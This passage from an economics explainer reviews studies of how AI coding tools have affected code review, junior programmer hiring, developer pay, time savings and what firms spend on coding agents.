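The company that set out to double its pull requests mostly dealt with the review bottleneck by automating reviews. By April 2026, the total number of pull requests had tripled but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, and the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

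The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is mildly reassuring. But this is a crude measure of trouble, because it misses code that works today but that nobody will understand when it needs changing next year. He and colleagues also didn't measure what the added code was worth.

It is also unclear how much newer models have improved on these results. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among Claude Code's earliest adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They attribute this mainly to better models rather than practice. A study by He and colleagues found no additional gain for AI users after the same release, but found that the gain rose steadily as developers used the tools more. Their test of the release was weak, though, because by then the company had few developers working without AI to compare against.

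The data in both studies end in spring 2026, so neither covers the models in use at the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI has slightly later figures for 41 people working on OpenAI's Codex. It estimated how many hours of effort each person's daily contributions represented. The share of working days with an estimate of 12 hours or more rose from 7% in the last quarter of 2025 to 25% between April and mid-June 2026. Epoch AI doesn't treat this as proof that AI caused the increase, and people who build a coding agent aren't typical users of it. But if agents are becoming able to review and release software as well as write it, the 26% ceiling will stop applying, because it holds only while those steps depend on a fixed amount of human work.

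## Hiring: which programmers employers still take on

By spring 2026, coding agents had increased the amount of code written far more than the amount of software finished, so employers had no obvious reason to need fewer programmers. There is little sign that programmers lost existing jobs because of AI. Chen and Stratton, for example, detected no job losses after firms adopted agents. The clearest change is in hiring, and it began before agents spread.

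### How contract dates reveal the effect of Copilot

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't can be a badly misleading way to measure its effect on hiring. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) shows that companies that later bought GitHub Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed down sharply in 2022, before they could buy it. Compared with other companies, their technical hiring fell by about 10% after ChatGPT's release, but their technical workforce was about 7% larger than before, so a researcher could use the same companies to argue that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

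Raymond and Dillon avoid this problem by using contract dates. The 5,414 multinational companies they study, which employ about 38% of US programmers, were already paying GitHub to host their code before the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. Each company had a regular contract review, usually once a year, that brought together its legal, security and purchasing staff. Adding Copilot at a review was easier than seeking their approval for a separate purchase. GitHub had set the review dates before Copilot's launch, so a company's date should have been unrelated to its hiring plans.

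A company reviewed in February 2023 can therefore be compared with one that had to wait until the autumn. A year after their reviews, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting. They were also hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month, including people who build, test, secure or support software.

That 7.6% is an average over all the reviewed companies, and for most of them the review made no difference to whether they had Copilot. Some would have bought it anyway and others still hadn't. If Copilot caused the whole decline, the companies that adopted it because of a review must have cut hiring by much more than the average. Raymond and Dillon estimate how much by dividing one effect by the other, using quarterly data:

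effect of adopting = effect of a review on hiring ÷ effect of a review on adoption = −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340

The hiring effects are in natural logarithms, so a change of −0.340 is a fall of 29%. A company that used to hire 55 technical workers a quarter would hire about 39.

The table converts their estimates for different groups into percentages.

| Workers hired | Change a year after the review, at companies that adopted because of it | 95% confidence interval |
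|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

All four intervals include zero, so the 29% and 40% figures are much less certain than they look. The evidence that Copilot reduced hiring is better than the evidence for how much. The simple effect of a review on monthly technical hiring is statistically significant after a year. So is its effect on the hiring of junior software engineers, which fell by about 10% across all reviewed companies. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in the hiring of experienced engineers, but their data can't rule out a large one.

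They also tested other explanations. If reviews had just coincided with annual budget cuts, hiring should also have dropped after reviews from before Copilot existed, but it didn't. A general hiring freeze should have affected accountants, but companies hired about as many of them as before. Interest rates are also an unlikely explanation, because they compared companies facing the same rates in the same month. Companies with early reviews were larger on average, but allowing for different trends by size and industry barely changed the results.

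Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, showed no detectable rise. The total technical workforce didn't change measurably either, because companies hire few people compared with the number they already employ. The average company in the study had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. Hiring 7.6% fewer means about 16 fewer people over a year, or 2% of the technical workforce.

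Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Raymond has held a Microsoft Research fellowship. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot to employers, though it isn't obvious which result would suit the company. A bigger limitation is that the data end in June 2025. They cover a tool that completed code and answered questions, at large companies that were 47 years old on average. Agents that do whole tasks might replace more of a programmer's work, and young companies might respond to cheaper software by hiring more people.

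### Why beginners were the ones affected

Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions from before Copilot's launch and score how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining and fixing code. Software engineers scored highest, at 47%, followed by application developers, data engineers and quality-assurance engineers. Infrastructure, cybersecurity and systems engineers scored lower. Design engineers, who in this sample mostly worked on hardware and physical products, scored lowest, at 5%.

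Hiring fell in junior jobs that consisted largely of coding. Neither seniority nor the amount of coding in a role predicted on its own where hiring would fall. The estimates for junior hiring are negative in the four roles with the most coding and positive in the other four, although most of the individual estimates are imprecise. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four coding-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduced this to 52%.

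Companies became choosier about experienced software engineers. New hires at that level were about 1.3 years further past their bachelor's degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Companies hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, but the number of these jobs they filled internally didn't change detectably. Someone who already knows a company's software may be better at judging whether AI has changed it correctly.

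Junior hiring has declined even though experiments have often found that beginners gain the most from AI assistance. Making juniors more productive doesn't necessarily lead an employer to hire more of them, because AI also speeds up the senior developers who could do the same work. A senior developer at the invoicing company might once have given the export feature to a junior because it would have taken the senior a week. If the senior can now build it in an afternoon with an AI tool, explaining the task to a junior and checking the result may no longer be worth the effort.

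The content of junior jobs is also changing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed about 9.4 million US job advertisements for all kinds of work from January 2021 to June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, employers advertised less work that AI could speed up. About 52% of this shift came from advertising different jobs and 39% from rewriting the tasks in similar ones. Advertising different jobs accounted for most of the shift in senior jobs, while junior jobs showed more of a mixture. Advertisements describe what employers want rather than what new employees end up doing, but a count of junior vacancies would miss these changes in content.

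### Young workers in payroll records

Payroll records cover a later period and many more occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for that work.

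Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there are now 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

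As in the Copilot study, the gap among young workers came from hiring. Separation rates fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so employers weren't pushing young people out at a higher rate. Base pay moved similarly in more and less exposed jobs, though it excludes bonuses and company shares.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those where they mostly work through problems with it. Employment of young workers fell where people handed over tasks, but there was no similar decline where they worked with the AI. This difference is harder to explain by a general slump in office work, but the data cover only one company's customers and rely on Claude's own classification of their conversations.

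Excluding computer occupations barely changes the main result, so a slump in technology hiring can't explain it. This also means the 19% isn't an estimate for programmers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap, partly because differences in education may explain some of it. In a related comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of people with degrees in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. Perhaps pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, which would have reduced employment in the occupations that hire them. Or perhaps AI is best at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Either explanation fits the data.

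Another reason for caution is that the gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 in the survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's clients tend to be larger firms, and young people may have found work at companies outside the sample. The two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points, in professional, information and financial services. Those sectors include most of the software industry, so the disagreement matters less for programmers than for the economy as a whole.

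### Interest rates and the trouble with 2022

Technical hiring started to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release and ten months before companies could buy the business version of Copilot. AI therefore can't have started the decline, but it may have made it deeper or longer. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, and higher rates make it more expensive to pay programmers now for software that will earn money later. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change in 2022 required US companies to spread deductions for software development over several years.

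The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet doubt that AI explains much of the decline in entry-level hiring and point to broader economic forces. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, which barely changed their 18-point gap. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how rates affect office work. Their stronger argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

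The pandemic complicates the timing further. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by about November 2022, only undid the earlier rise. A return to normal doesn't explain the other 17, but something other than AI might. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention remote work, which can make it harder for beginners to learn from coworkers. Their estimates change little when they adjust for it, but another team using different data found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI.

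Earlier downturns provide some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Meng and Chen report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) that similar relative declines occurred around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. They also cite a Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker, which found a 12.4% decline in employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. In Denmark, the decline among young workers wasn't concentrated in workplaces that encouraged employees to use AI, where one would expect it to be if AI were the cause. In the United States, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the sharpest declines in the states that use Claude most, though those states differ in many other ways.

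Average technical hiring at the companies Raymond and Dillon studied fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from about 55 to 39 people a quarter. This percentage happens to match their estimate for Copilot adopters. They attribute between 10% and 51% of the decline to Copilot, depending on which companies they assume it affected. The 51% figure is correct only if every adopter cut hiring as much as those that adopted because of a review. At least half of the decline therefore probably had other causes, which could include other uses of AI.

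### How many coding jobs are missing

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used a monthly government survey to track total employment in occupations where programming is an important skill. These occupations made up about 3.7% of US employment in 2022. The number of people working in them grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since.

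Some of that slowdown could have happened because the industries that employ coders were struggling. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank. Higher interest rates might lead a software company to employ fewer people, but there is no obvious reason they would make it cut coders more than salespeople. Compared with this benchmark, coder employment grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT than before.

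Over three years, that comes to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than would otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto stress that this isn't a count of jobs AI eliminated. Many of the people who would have held those coding jobs probably work in other occupations, perhaps as managers who now write some code with AI. AI may also raise demand for workers elsewhere in the economy, which the calculation leaves out.

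The estimate also has weaknesses. A statistical test dates the change to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, while the gap only becomes large in mid-2024. Crane and Soto think the test's date may reflect the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI. The results also lose statistical significance in about half of their checks when they define coders somewhat more narrowly or broadly. The tax change is a particular concern because it raised the cost of developers specifically. But the slowdown also appears in industries that employ relatively few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less.

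Many other studies find no clear fall in employment in exposed occupations, but Meng and Chen show why it is premature to conclude that AI isn't eliminating jobs. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers spent only 4% to 6% of their working hours using generative AI, and they reported saving about 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had cut employment by the full share of hours saved, it would have fallen by only about 2%, which a survey could easily miss.

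Meng and Chen re-estimated one of the best-known comparisons to measure how large a loss of employment it could have missed. Workers reported saving about 36 hours for every 100 they spent using AI. The employment data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 39 hours of work per 100 hours of AI use, so they can't rule out that every saved hour became lost employment. The margin between 36 and 39 is thin, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. But their main point, that a finding of no effect is reassuring only if the study could have detected one, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

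### Deciding, delivering and the junior job

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even much better models won't by themselves lead to mass layoffs of software engineers, because AI speeds up writing code but not deciding what to build or delivering it. At the invoicing company, someone still has to decide what the export feature should do with disputed invoices, and take responsibility when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an observation that chief executives are especially likely to overestimate AI, because they can build a prototype quickly and don't see the 90% of the work needed to turn it into a product.

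There is a good case that companies exaggerate AI's part in layoffs. When Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, it said AI let it work with smaller teams, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap also cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people, after an activist investor had demanded cost cuts. New York requires companies that file legal notice of a mass layoff to disclose whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only one company had reported that it was, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Employers may have reasons not to report AI on the form, but it is striking that almost none do when some credit it in announcements to investors.

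Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI affects employment mainly by slowing hiring, so layoffs are the wrong measure of its effect. Companies that dismiss experienced staff lose the knowledge they need to use AI well. Their argument fits both the Copilot and the payroll evidence.

Their account also helps to explain which jobs suffered. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding jobs consist largely of separate, well-defined tasks that someone else specifies and checks. Experienced engineers write code too, but they also design systems, judge what the business needs and coordinate with other teams. If AI mainly shortens the work between specifying a task and checking the result, jobs that consist mostly of that work are the least protected. The hiring results fit this prediction well, including the apparent growth in junior jobs with less coding.

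But the same results make the argument less comforting. Deciding and delivering protect the people who already do that work, but most people learn it by first writing code for someone else for some years. AI could therefore have made it harder to become a software engineer even though it hasn't replaced software engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for something like this when they say that individual careers may be rocky even if overall demand is healthy.

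Employers may also be acting on what they expect AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large workforce cuts in anticipation of AI but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. Raymond and Dillon can't separate these two motives in their data. Acting on expectations could explain why junior hiring fell while finished output barely rose. Companies may start hiring beginners again if those expectations were too high. But if agents become as good at reviewing and releasing software as they are at writing it, experienced engineers could face the same decline in hiring.

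### The people who were never hired

Most of the direct loss falls on people who would otherwise have been hired. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot reduced junior hiring in coding-heavy roles by about seven people a quarter at the average company. Programmers who kept their jobs may also have lost out, since fewer openings elsewhere weaken their position when they ask for a raise.

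Those people may have found work at smaller companies or in systems and infrastructure, but Raymond and Dillon don't follow individuals. Some may have ended up with a worse first job rather than no job. That setback could last, because employers have started asking for more experience while offering fewer chances to get it. Employers could eventually suffer too, from a shortage of experienced engineers. Experienced software engineers in the study had finished their bachelor's degrees almost nine years earlier on average, so a shortage caused by the missing junior hires of 2023 and 2024 might not appear until the 2030s.

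This loss is hard to observe directly. A laid-off worker appears in a company's records and perhaps in a legal notice. An applicant who would have got a junior job in 2021 but didn't get one in 2024 appears in neither, and usually cannot know whether AI was the reason. Surveys about how much time AI saves programmers, or whether their work still feels like their own, reach people who have programming jobs. A company could hire no beginners for three years, and every developer who answered its staff survey could still truthfully report no harm from AI.

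## Pay: whether wages follow output

Programmers who kept their jobs have mostly kept their pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the median US software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, up 2.2% from $133,080 in May 2024. Prices rose slightly more over the same year, so the typical developer got no real raise just as coding agents began to spread.

Flat pay doesn't prove that employers kept the gain from AI. Chen and Stratton found that firms finished at most 12% more work after adopting agents, and possibly no more at all, so there may have been little gain to share. Even with flat pay, developers could have lost from AI if they would have got bigger raises without it, or gained if they now do less work for the same salary.

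### What software engineers earn at different levels

Average pay in the software industry has grown much faster than the median developer's salary. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis reports that weekly pay in computer systems design, the sector that includes companies that build software for clients, has risen by 16.7% since autumn 2022, before adjusting for inflation. Nationwide, it has risen by 7.5%. Employment in computer systems design fell by 5%.

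Some of that increase probably comes from a change in who is employed. If the missing 5% of workers had earned 60% of the average, their absence alone would raise average pay by about 2%. Companies that adopted Copilot also began hiring more experienced engineers, which pushes the average up further. But only a very large change in the mix of workers could explain the sector's whole nine-point lead.

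Salary figures also leave out equity, the company shares that many software engineers receive as part of their pay. The best public figures on equity come from Carta, whose software startups use to track their shareholders. Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* reports that the median salary of startup employees who don't manage anyone rose by 6.4% over two years, and the median first grant of shares by almost 11%. For engineers who build AI systems, salaries rose by 9.1% and first grants by 31% between January 2024 and February 2026. Engineers in general gained less. Carta's *How Startup Compensation Is Changing by Function*, which covers mid-level staff and junior managers, puts engineering salaries 6% and equity 15% above their January 2023 levels.

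Like a founder, a developer with shares benefits if AI makes the company more valuable. But startup shares often end up worth nothing, so a 31% larger grant isn't comparable to a 31% higher salary. Carta attributes the larger packages to smaller teams, which leave more money for each employee. Investors' enthusiasm for AI companies, which received about 40% of the money invested in startups on Carta in 2025, could explain them equally well.

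Evidence on how pay growth differs between junior and senior programmers is thinner. Pave's *Tech Salary Benchmarks for Employers 2026* describes senior and principal engineers as driving pay growth in software engineering while entry-level hiring shrinks. Pave sells pay data to employers, and its report describes the market in general terms without estimating how far pay at different levels has diverged. The best source that measures differences by seniority covers office work more broadly.

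### Lower pay for people starting new jobs

Azar and colleagues studied US industries that rely heavily on office work, including information, finance and professional services. They ranked jobs by AI exposure and measured how pay in a highly exposed job (90th percentile) changed after ChatGPT's release, relative to pay in a job with little exposure (10th percentile). The table shows the results, adjusted for inflation.

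| Measure of pay | Data up to | Change in the highly exposed job, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay of all workers, from an official survey | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay advertised in job postings | June 2026 | −8.7% |
| Estimated starting pay in new jobs | June 2026 | −10.8% |

The official survey showed no detectable change in employment, so pay seems to have adjusted before the number of jobs did. For advertised and starting pay, Azar and colleagues compared occupations within the same company and year, so a company's general financial trouble can't explain the gap. They also adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home. The starting-pay figures are partly modelled by Revelio, which collects online career profiles and job postings, but the advertised-pay figures come directly from the postings and show a similar fall.

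The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The official estimate uses weights that make highly exposed occupations more comparable with the rest, and without them it shrinks to about a quarter of its size. The starting-pay estimate falls by more than half if every group of jobs counts equally, regardless of size. But it nearly doubles in the strictest comparison, which removes anything that affected an occupation as a whole within a particular company or city.

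The effect on starting pay was about 40% larger than average in the information industry, which includes software publishers, and about a third smaller than average in professional services, which includes companies that build software for clients. Both industries also employ many people who don't program.

By 2026, starting pay in the highly exposed job had fallen by 7.5% for juniors and 3.2% for mid-level workers, relative to the job with little exposure. The estimated 1.8% fall for senior workers is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The overall fall of 10.8% is larger than the fall at any level. This may be because Azar and colleagues estimated each figure on a different sample, but some of the overall fall may also come from a change in the mix of new positions rather than lower pay at a given level.

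Rank seems to matter more than age. Pay fell for juniors in every age group, and the largest estimated drop was for those over 40. Someone who retrains as a programmer at 45 may therefore get offers as weak as a new graduate's, or weaker.

Learning to use AI helps individual workers, but perhaps only while few others have done it. Workers who listed generative AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8–9% higher than similar colleagues who didn't. Yet a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of workers listing such skills was associated with 1.2–1.5% lower starting pay for the whole group. Neither figure shows cause and effect, because people choose what to put on their profiles, but both fit the argument that a skill raises pay only if it is hard to replace.

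### Where experience pays

Davis looked at the experience premium in 205 occupations, which is the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners in the same occupation. The median premium is 40%, but premiums range from under 10% for fast-food cooks to over 100% for lawyers.

Across all 205 occupations, Davis found no relationship between AI exposure and pay growth since 2022. Davis found a pattern only after allowing for the experience premium. In an occupation with no premium, pay grew 0.28 percentage points a year more slowly for each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. At the median premium, the difference was 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In occupations with some of the highest premiums, pay grew 0.2 points faster with greater exposure.

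Davis's explanation is that AI can replace knowledge that people learn from books but not what they pick up on the job. For example, a programmer can learn the rules of a language and the standard way to sort a list from books, but learns on the job why the invoicing company's tax calculation rounds differently for its oldest customers.

These effects are small. A difference of 0.28 points a year adds up to less than 1% of pay after three years. Azar and colleagues compare jobs within the same company, but Davis doesn't, so differences between industries could account for some of the pattern Davis finds. Both analyses suggest that workers with little experience have done worst, but only Davis finds any sign that exposure has raised experienced workers' pay. Azar and colleagues find only that senior workers haven't clearly lost.

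### Fewer outside offers and employers' power over pay

Many developers get a raise by moving to another company, or by showing their manager an offer from one. Azar and colleagues found that such moves have become less common in exposed jobs. The share of workers who moved directly to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points in a highly exposed job relative to a less exposed one, or about 29% of its earlier level. The share who left and stayed out of work did not clearly change.

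Startups show the same slowdown, although AI is only one possible cause. Carta recorded 65% fewer new hires in January 2026 than in January 2022 and 40% fewer voluntary departures than at their peak in June 2022. Both figures may change slightly as companies finish updating their records.

Workers with fewer other jobs to choose from are less likely to leave over pay, so their employer can more easily hold wages down. Azar and colleagues measured this with the separation elasticity, the percentage change in the chance that a worker leaves when pay rises by 1%. Their average estimate is −2.27, which means that if 15% of a company's developers normally leave each year, a 10% pay cut would raise that to about 18.4%.

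A pay cut also deters applicants. The usual shortcut is to assume that this effect is equally strong, so the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, *s*, is 2 × 2.27 = 4.54. In the wage formula for a powerful employer, workers then receive *s*/(1 + *s*) of what they contribute, which is 4.54/5.54, or 82%. A developer who earns $150,000 would therefore contribute about $183,000.

Azar and colleagues also estimated the elasticity before and after ChatGPT's release at different levels of exposure. The table converts these estimates into the share of their contribution that workers would receive under the formula. The last column shows how far pay would fall if the contribution stayed the same.

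| Jobs, by AI exposure | *s* before | *s* after | Workers' share before | Workers' share after | Implied change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 3.7 | 2.7 | 79% | 73% | −7% |
| Middle fifth | 4.6 | 2.9 | 82% | 74% | −10% |
| Most exposed fifth | 10.3 | 5.9 | 91% | 85% | −6% |

Azar and colleagues emphasise that the gap between what workers contribute and what they are paid, as a percentage of pay, grew by 75% in the most exposed jobs and only 38% in the least exposed. But the gap in the most exposed jobs was small to begin with. Taken literally, the formula implies that employers' growing power cost the most exposed workers a slightly smaller share of their pay than it cost the least exposed. Employers' growing power therefore can't explain why exposed jobs fell behind the others.

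A more likely reason is that employers became less willing to pay for work that AI can partly do, which would reduce both pay and the number of outside offers. Azar and colleagues accept that their estimates can't separate weaker demand from other causes, and they present the formula as an illustration.

The distinction affects who benefits. If employers have gained power, each developer produces the same value but keeps less of it. If demand has weakened, an additional developer is now worth less to the employer, who isn't necessarily making more money from each developer.

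### Danish workers who use AI

Danish data allow a more direct test, because researchers can link survey answers about AI use to official pay records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and teaching.

Workers who used AI chatbots earned more than similar colleagues who didn't, by about 9% if their employer encouraged it and 4% if not. But they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how the two groups' pay changed rather than how much each earned. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they detected no effect of using AI on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction.

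They found no effect on pay even among people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day. An hour is about an eighth of a working day, so if pay followed output one for one, these workers should have been earning over 10% more. Some may have overestimated the time they saved, but what workers said about their pay matched the finding. Of all the workers who used AI, 97.7% said it hadn't affected their earnings.

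Software developers are a particularly useful test case because most negotiate their pay individually, unlike Danish teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements. Developers also reported some of the largest time savings from AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on their earnings either. However, estimates for single occupations are less precise than the overall result, so a modest raise or cut remains possible.

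AI users who changed occupation did see their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, and they tended to move into better-paid work where AI was more useful. People often change occupation for better pay, so the whole 12 points can't be attributed to AI. Too few AI users switched to change the average much.

### Why the American and Danish results differ

Employers can lower pay for new recruits more easily than for existing staff. Suppose a company cuts starting pay by 10%, leaves other pay unchanged and replaces 15% of its staff each year. Its average pay will be only 1.5% lower after one year and about 4% lower after three. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly followed people who already had jobs, while the largest American effects are in new offers. American payroll records also fit this explanation, since base pay moved similarly in more and less exposed jobs.

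The Danish records also stop in December 2024. Azar and colleagues estimate that the American gap in starting pay was only about 4% in 2024 and had more than doubled by June 2026. Many Danish workers in the study were using chatbots to draft text or answer questions, and few can have been using the coding agents that began to spread in 2025.

The two teams also made different comparisons. One compared workers who use AI with workers who don't, while Azar and colleagues compared whole occupations. If AI made code easier to produce and every employer responded by offering all developers 5% less, users and non-users would lose the same amount, and comparing them would show no effect. Azar and colleagues could detect such a loss. But their measure of exposure doesn't show who uses AI, so they could also attribute to AI a loss that exposed occupations suffered for another reason.

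Humlum and Vestergaard checked whether pay had fallen for chatbot users and non-users alike. The 11 occupations they studied accounted for about 20% of all Danish earnings both before and after chatbots arrived, which makes a large fall in pay across those occupations unlikely. Almost all non-users also said AI hadn't changed their earnings, but that is weaker evidence, because people rarely know what raise they would otherwise have received.

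Differences between Denmark and the United States probably matter less for programmers than for other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard write that Danish employers can hire and fire about as freely as American ones, and Danish developers' pay can change each year. If AI had made established developers much more valuable, their pay could have risen.

Finally, the American figures describe relative pay. If pay rose by 6% after inflation in the job with little exposure and by about 1% in the highly exposed one, Azar and colleagues would report a fall of nearly 5%, even though pay had risen in both. The investment company Apollo also measured relative pay, in a paper described in Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*. It found that real pay growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points lower in 11 highly exposed occupations, including computer programming, than in jobs with low exposure.

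Axios points out that some of Apollo's gap could come from building AI data centres, which has raised pay for electricians and builders. That explanation fits the findings of Azar and colleagues less well, because they left out the construction industry and compared people within the same companies. The evidence as a whole suggests that AI has barely changed pay for people who stay in their jobs but has started to weaken the offers others receive, especially juniors.

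### Time saved as an unpaid gain

A developer whose salary stays the same can still gain if the job takes less effort. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) looked for such gains in a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the time each task took and, separately, how much the workers now produced, with their earlier output set at 100.

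Workers who had used AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8% of their working time with it, though about half saved little or no time. Those who saved a lot of time were no more likely to report producing more than those who saved none (the correlation between time saved and extra output was 0.008).

Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gain as leisure during working hours, but their figures support a weaker version of this claim. The share of work time that users spent on breaks or idle rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. A saving of 3.8% is up to an hour and a half, so extra leisure accounts for little more than a third of it. Errors in people's estimates could also hide a real link between time saved and output.

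Of the Danish workers who used AI, 85% said they spent the time it saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Some may have been reluctant to admit to taking breaks. If their answers are accurate, though, most of the benefit went to their employers, because they did more work for the same pay.

A developer who earns $60 an hour and values free time at the same rate gains about $31 a week, or $1,600 a year, from about half an hour of extra free time each week. Pay records don't show this gain. Suh and Oh also found that workers who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction. Saving an extra 10% of working time was associated with an increase of about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5, even among workers whose output had changed by the same amount.

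Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may accept unchanged pay because AI makes their jobs easier or more interesting. That would help explain why technical workers told METR they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. People who value the tools that much have less reason to demand a raise for using them.

But saved time is less secure than a raise, because workers can keep it only until managers learn how quickly the work can now be done.

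## What software firms, their customers and AI vendors gain

Programmers' pay has barely changed, so any money that coding agents save must mostly go to their employers, the employers' customers or the AI vendors. One of the largest vendors now publishes detailed accounts. The evidence on software firms is much less complete, and customers' gains are the hardest to observe.

### What employers spend on coding agents

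The company that set out to double its pull requests was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April 2026, or about $10,300 a year. At that rate, a company with ten developers would spend over $100,000 a year. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that 11,900 of Anthropic's customers now each spend more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. About 250 of them spend more than $10 million, according to Rijo.

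Existing customers account for much of this growth. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending roughly nine times as much.

Developers seem to cost far more to equip with AI than other office workers. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, puts the average cost for business users who don't write code at under $75 a month. The $856 figure for developers comes from one company that was pushing its engineers to use agents, so the usual gap may be smaller.

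Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). An agent uses tokens whenever it reads a file, runs a test or tries again after a mistake, so customers who pay by the token also pay for its failed attempts. Some organisations have cut back on Claude Code because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

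For a developer who produces $200,000 of software a year, a $10,300 annual AI bill pays for itself only if finished output rises by more than 5%. If output rose by 12%, the highest average gain consistent with Chen and Stratton's data, the AI vendor would receive 43% of the value of the extra software. If it rose by 5%, the vendor would receive all of it. Few companies in their study are likely to have spent this much per developer, so companies that do may also get more from the tools.

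### What software firms keep

Software firms have kept selling. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software, which firms sell ready-made to many customers, rose from 46.3% of US private software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. US software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, less than 2% below the November 2022 peak.

Neither figure shows what publishers charged or what profit they made. Packaged software could have gained share because publishers raised prices or because customers bought more of it. Sales have held up while staff numbers have stayed nearly flat, so revenue per employee has probably risen, but it can rise without anyone at the firm being better off.

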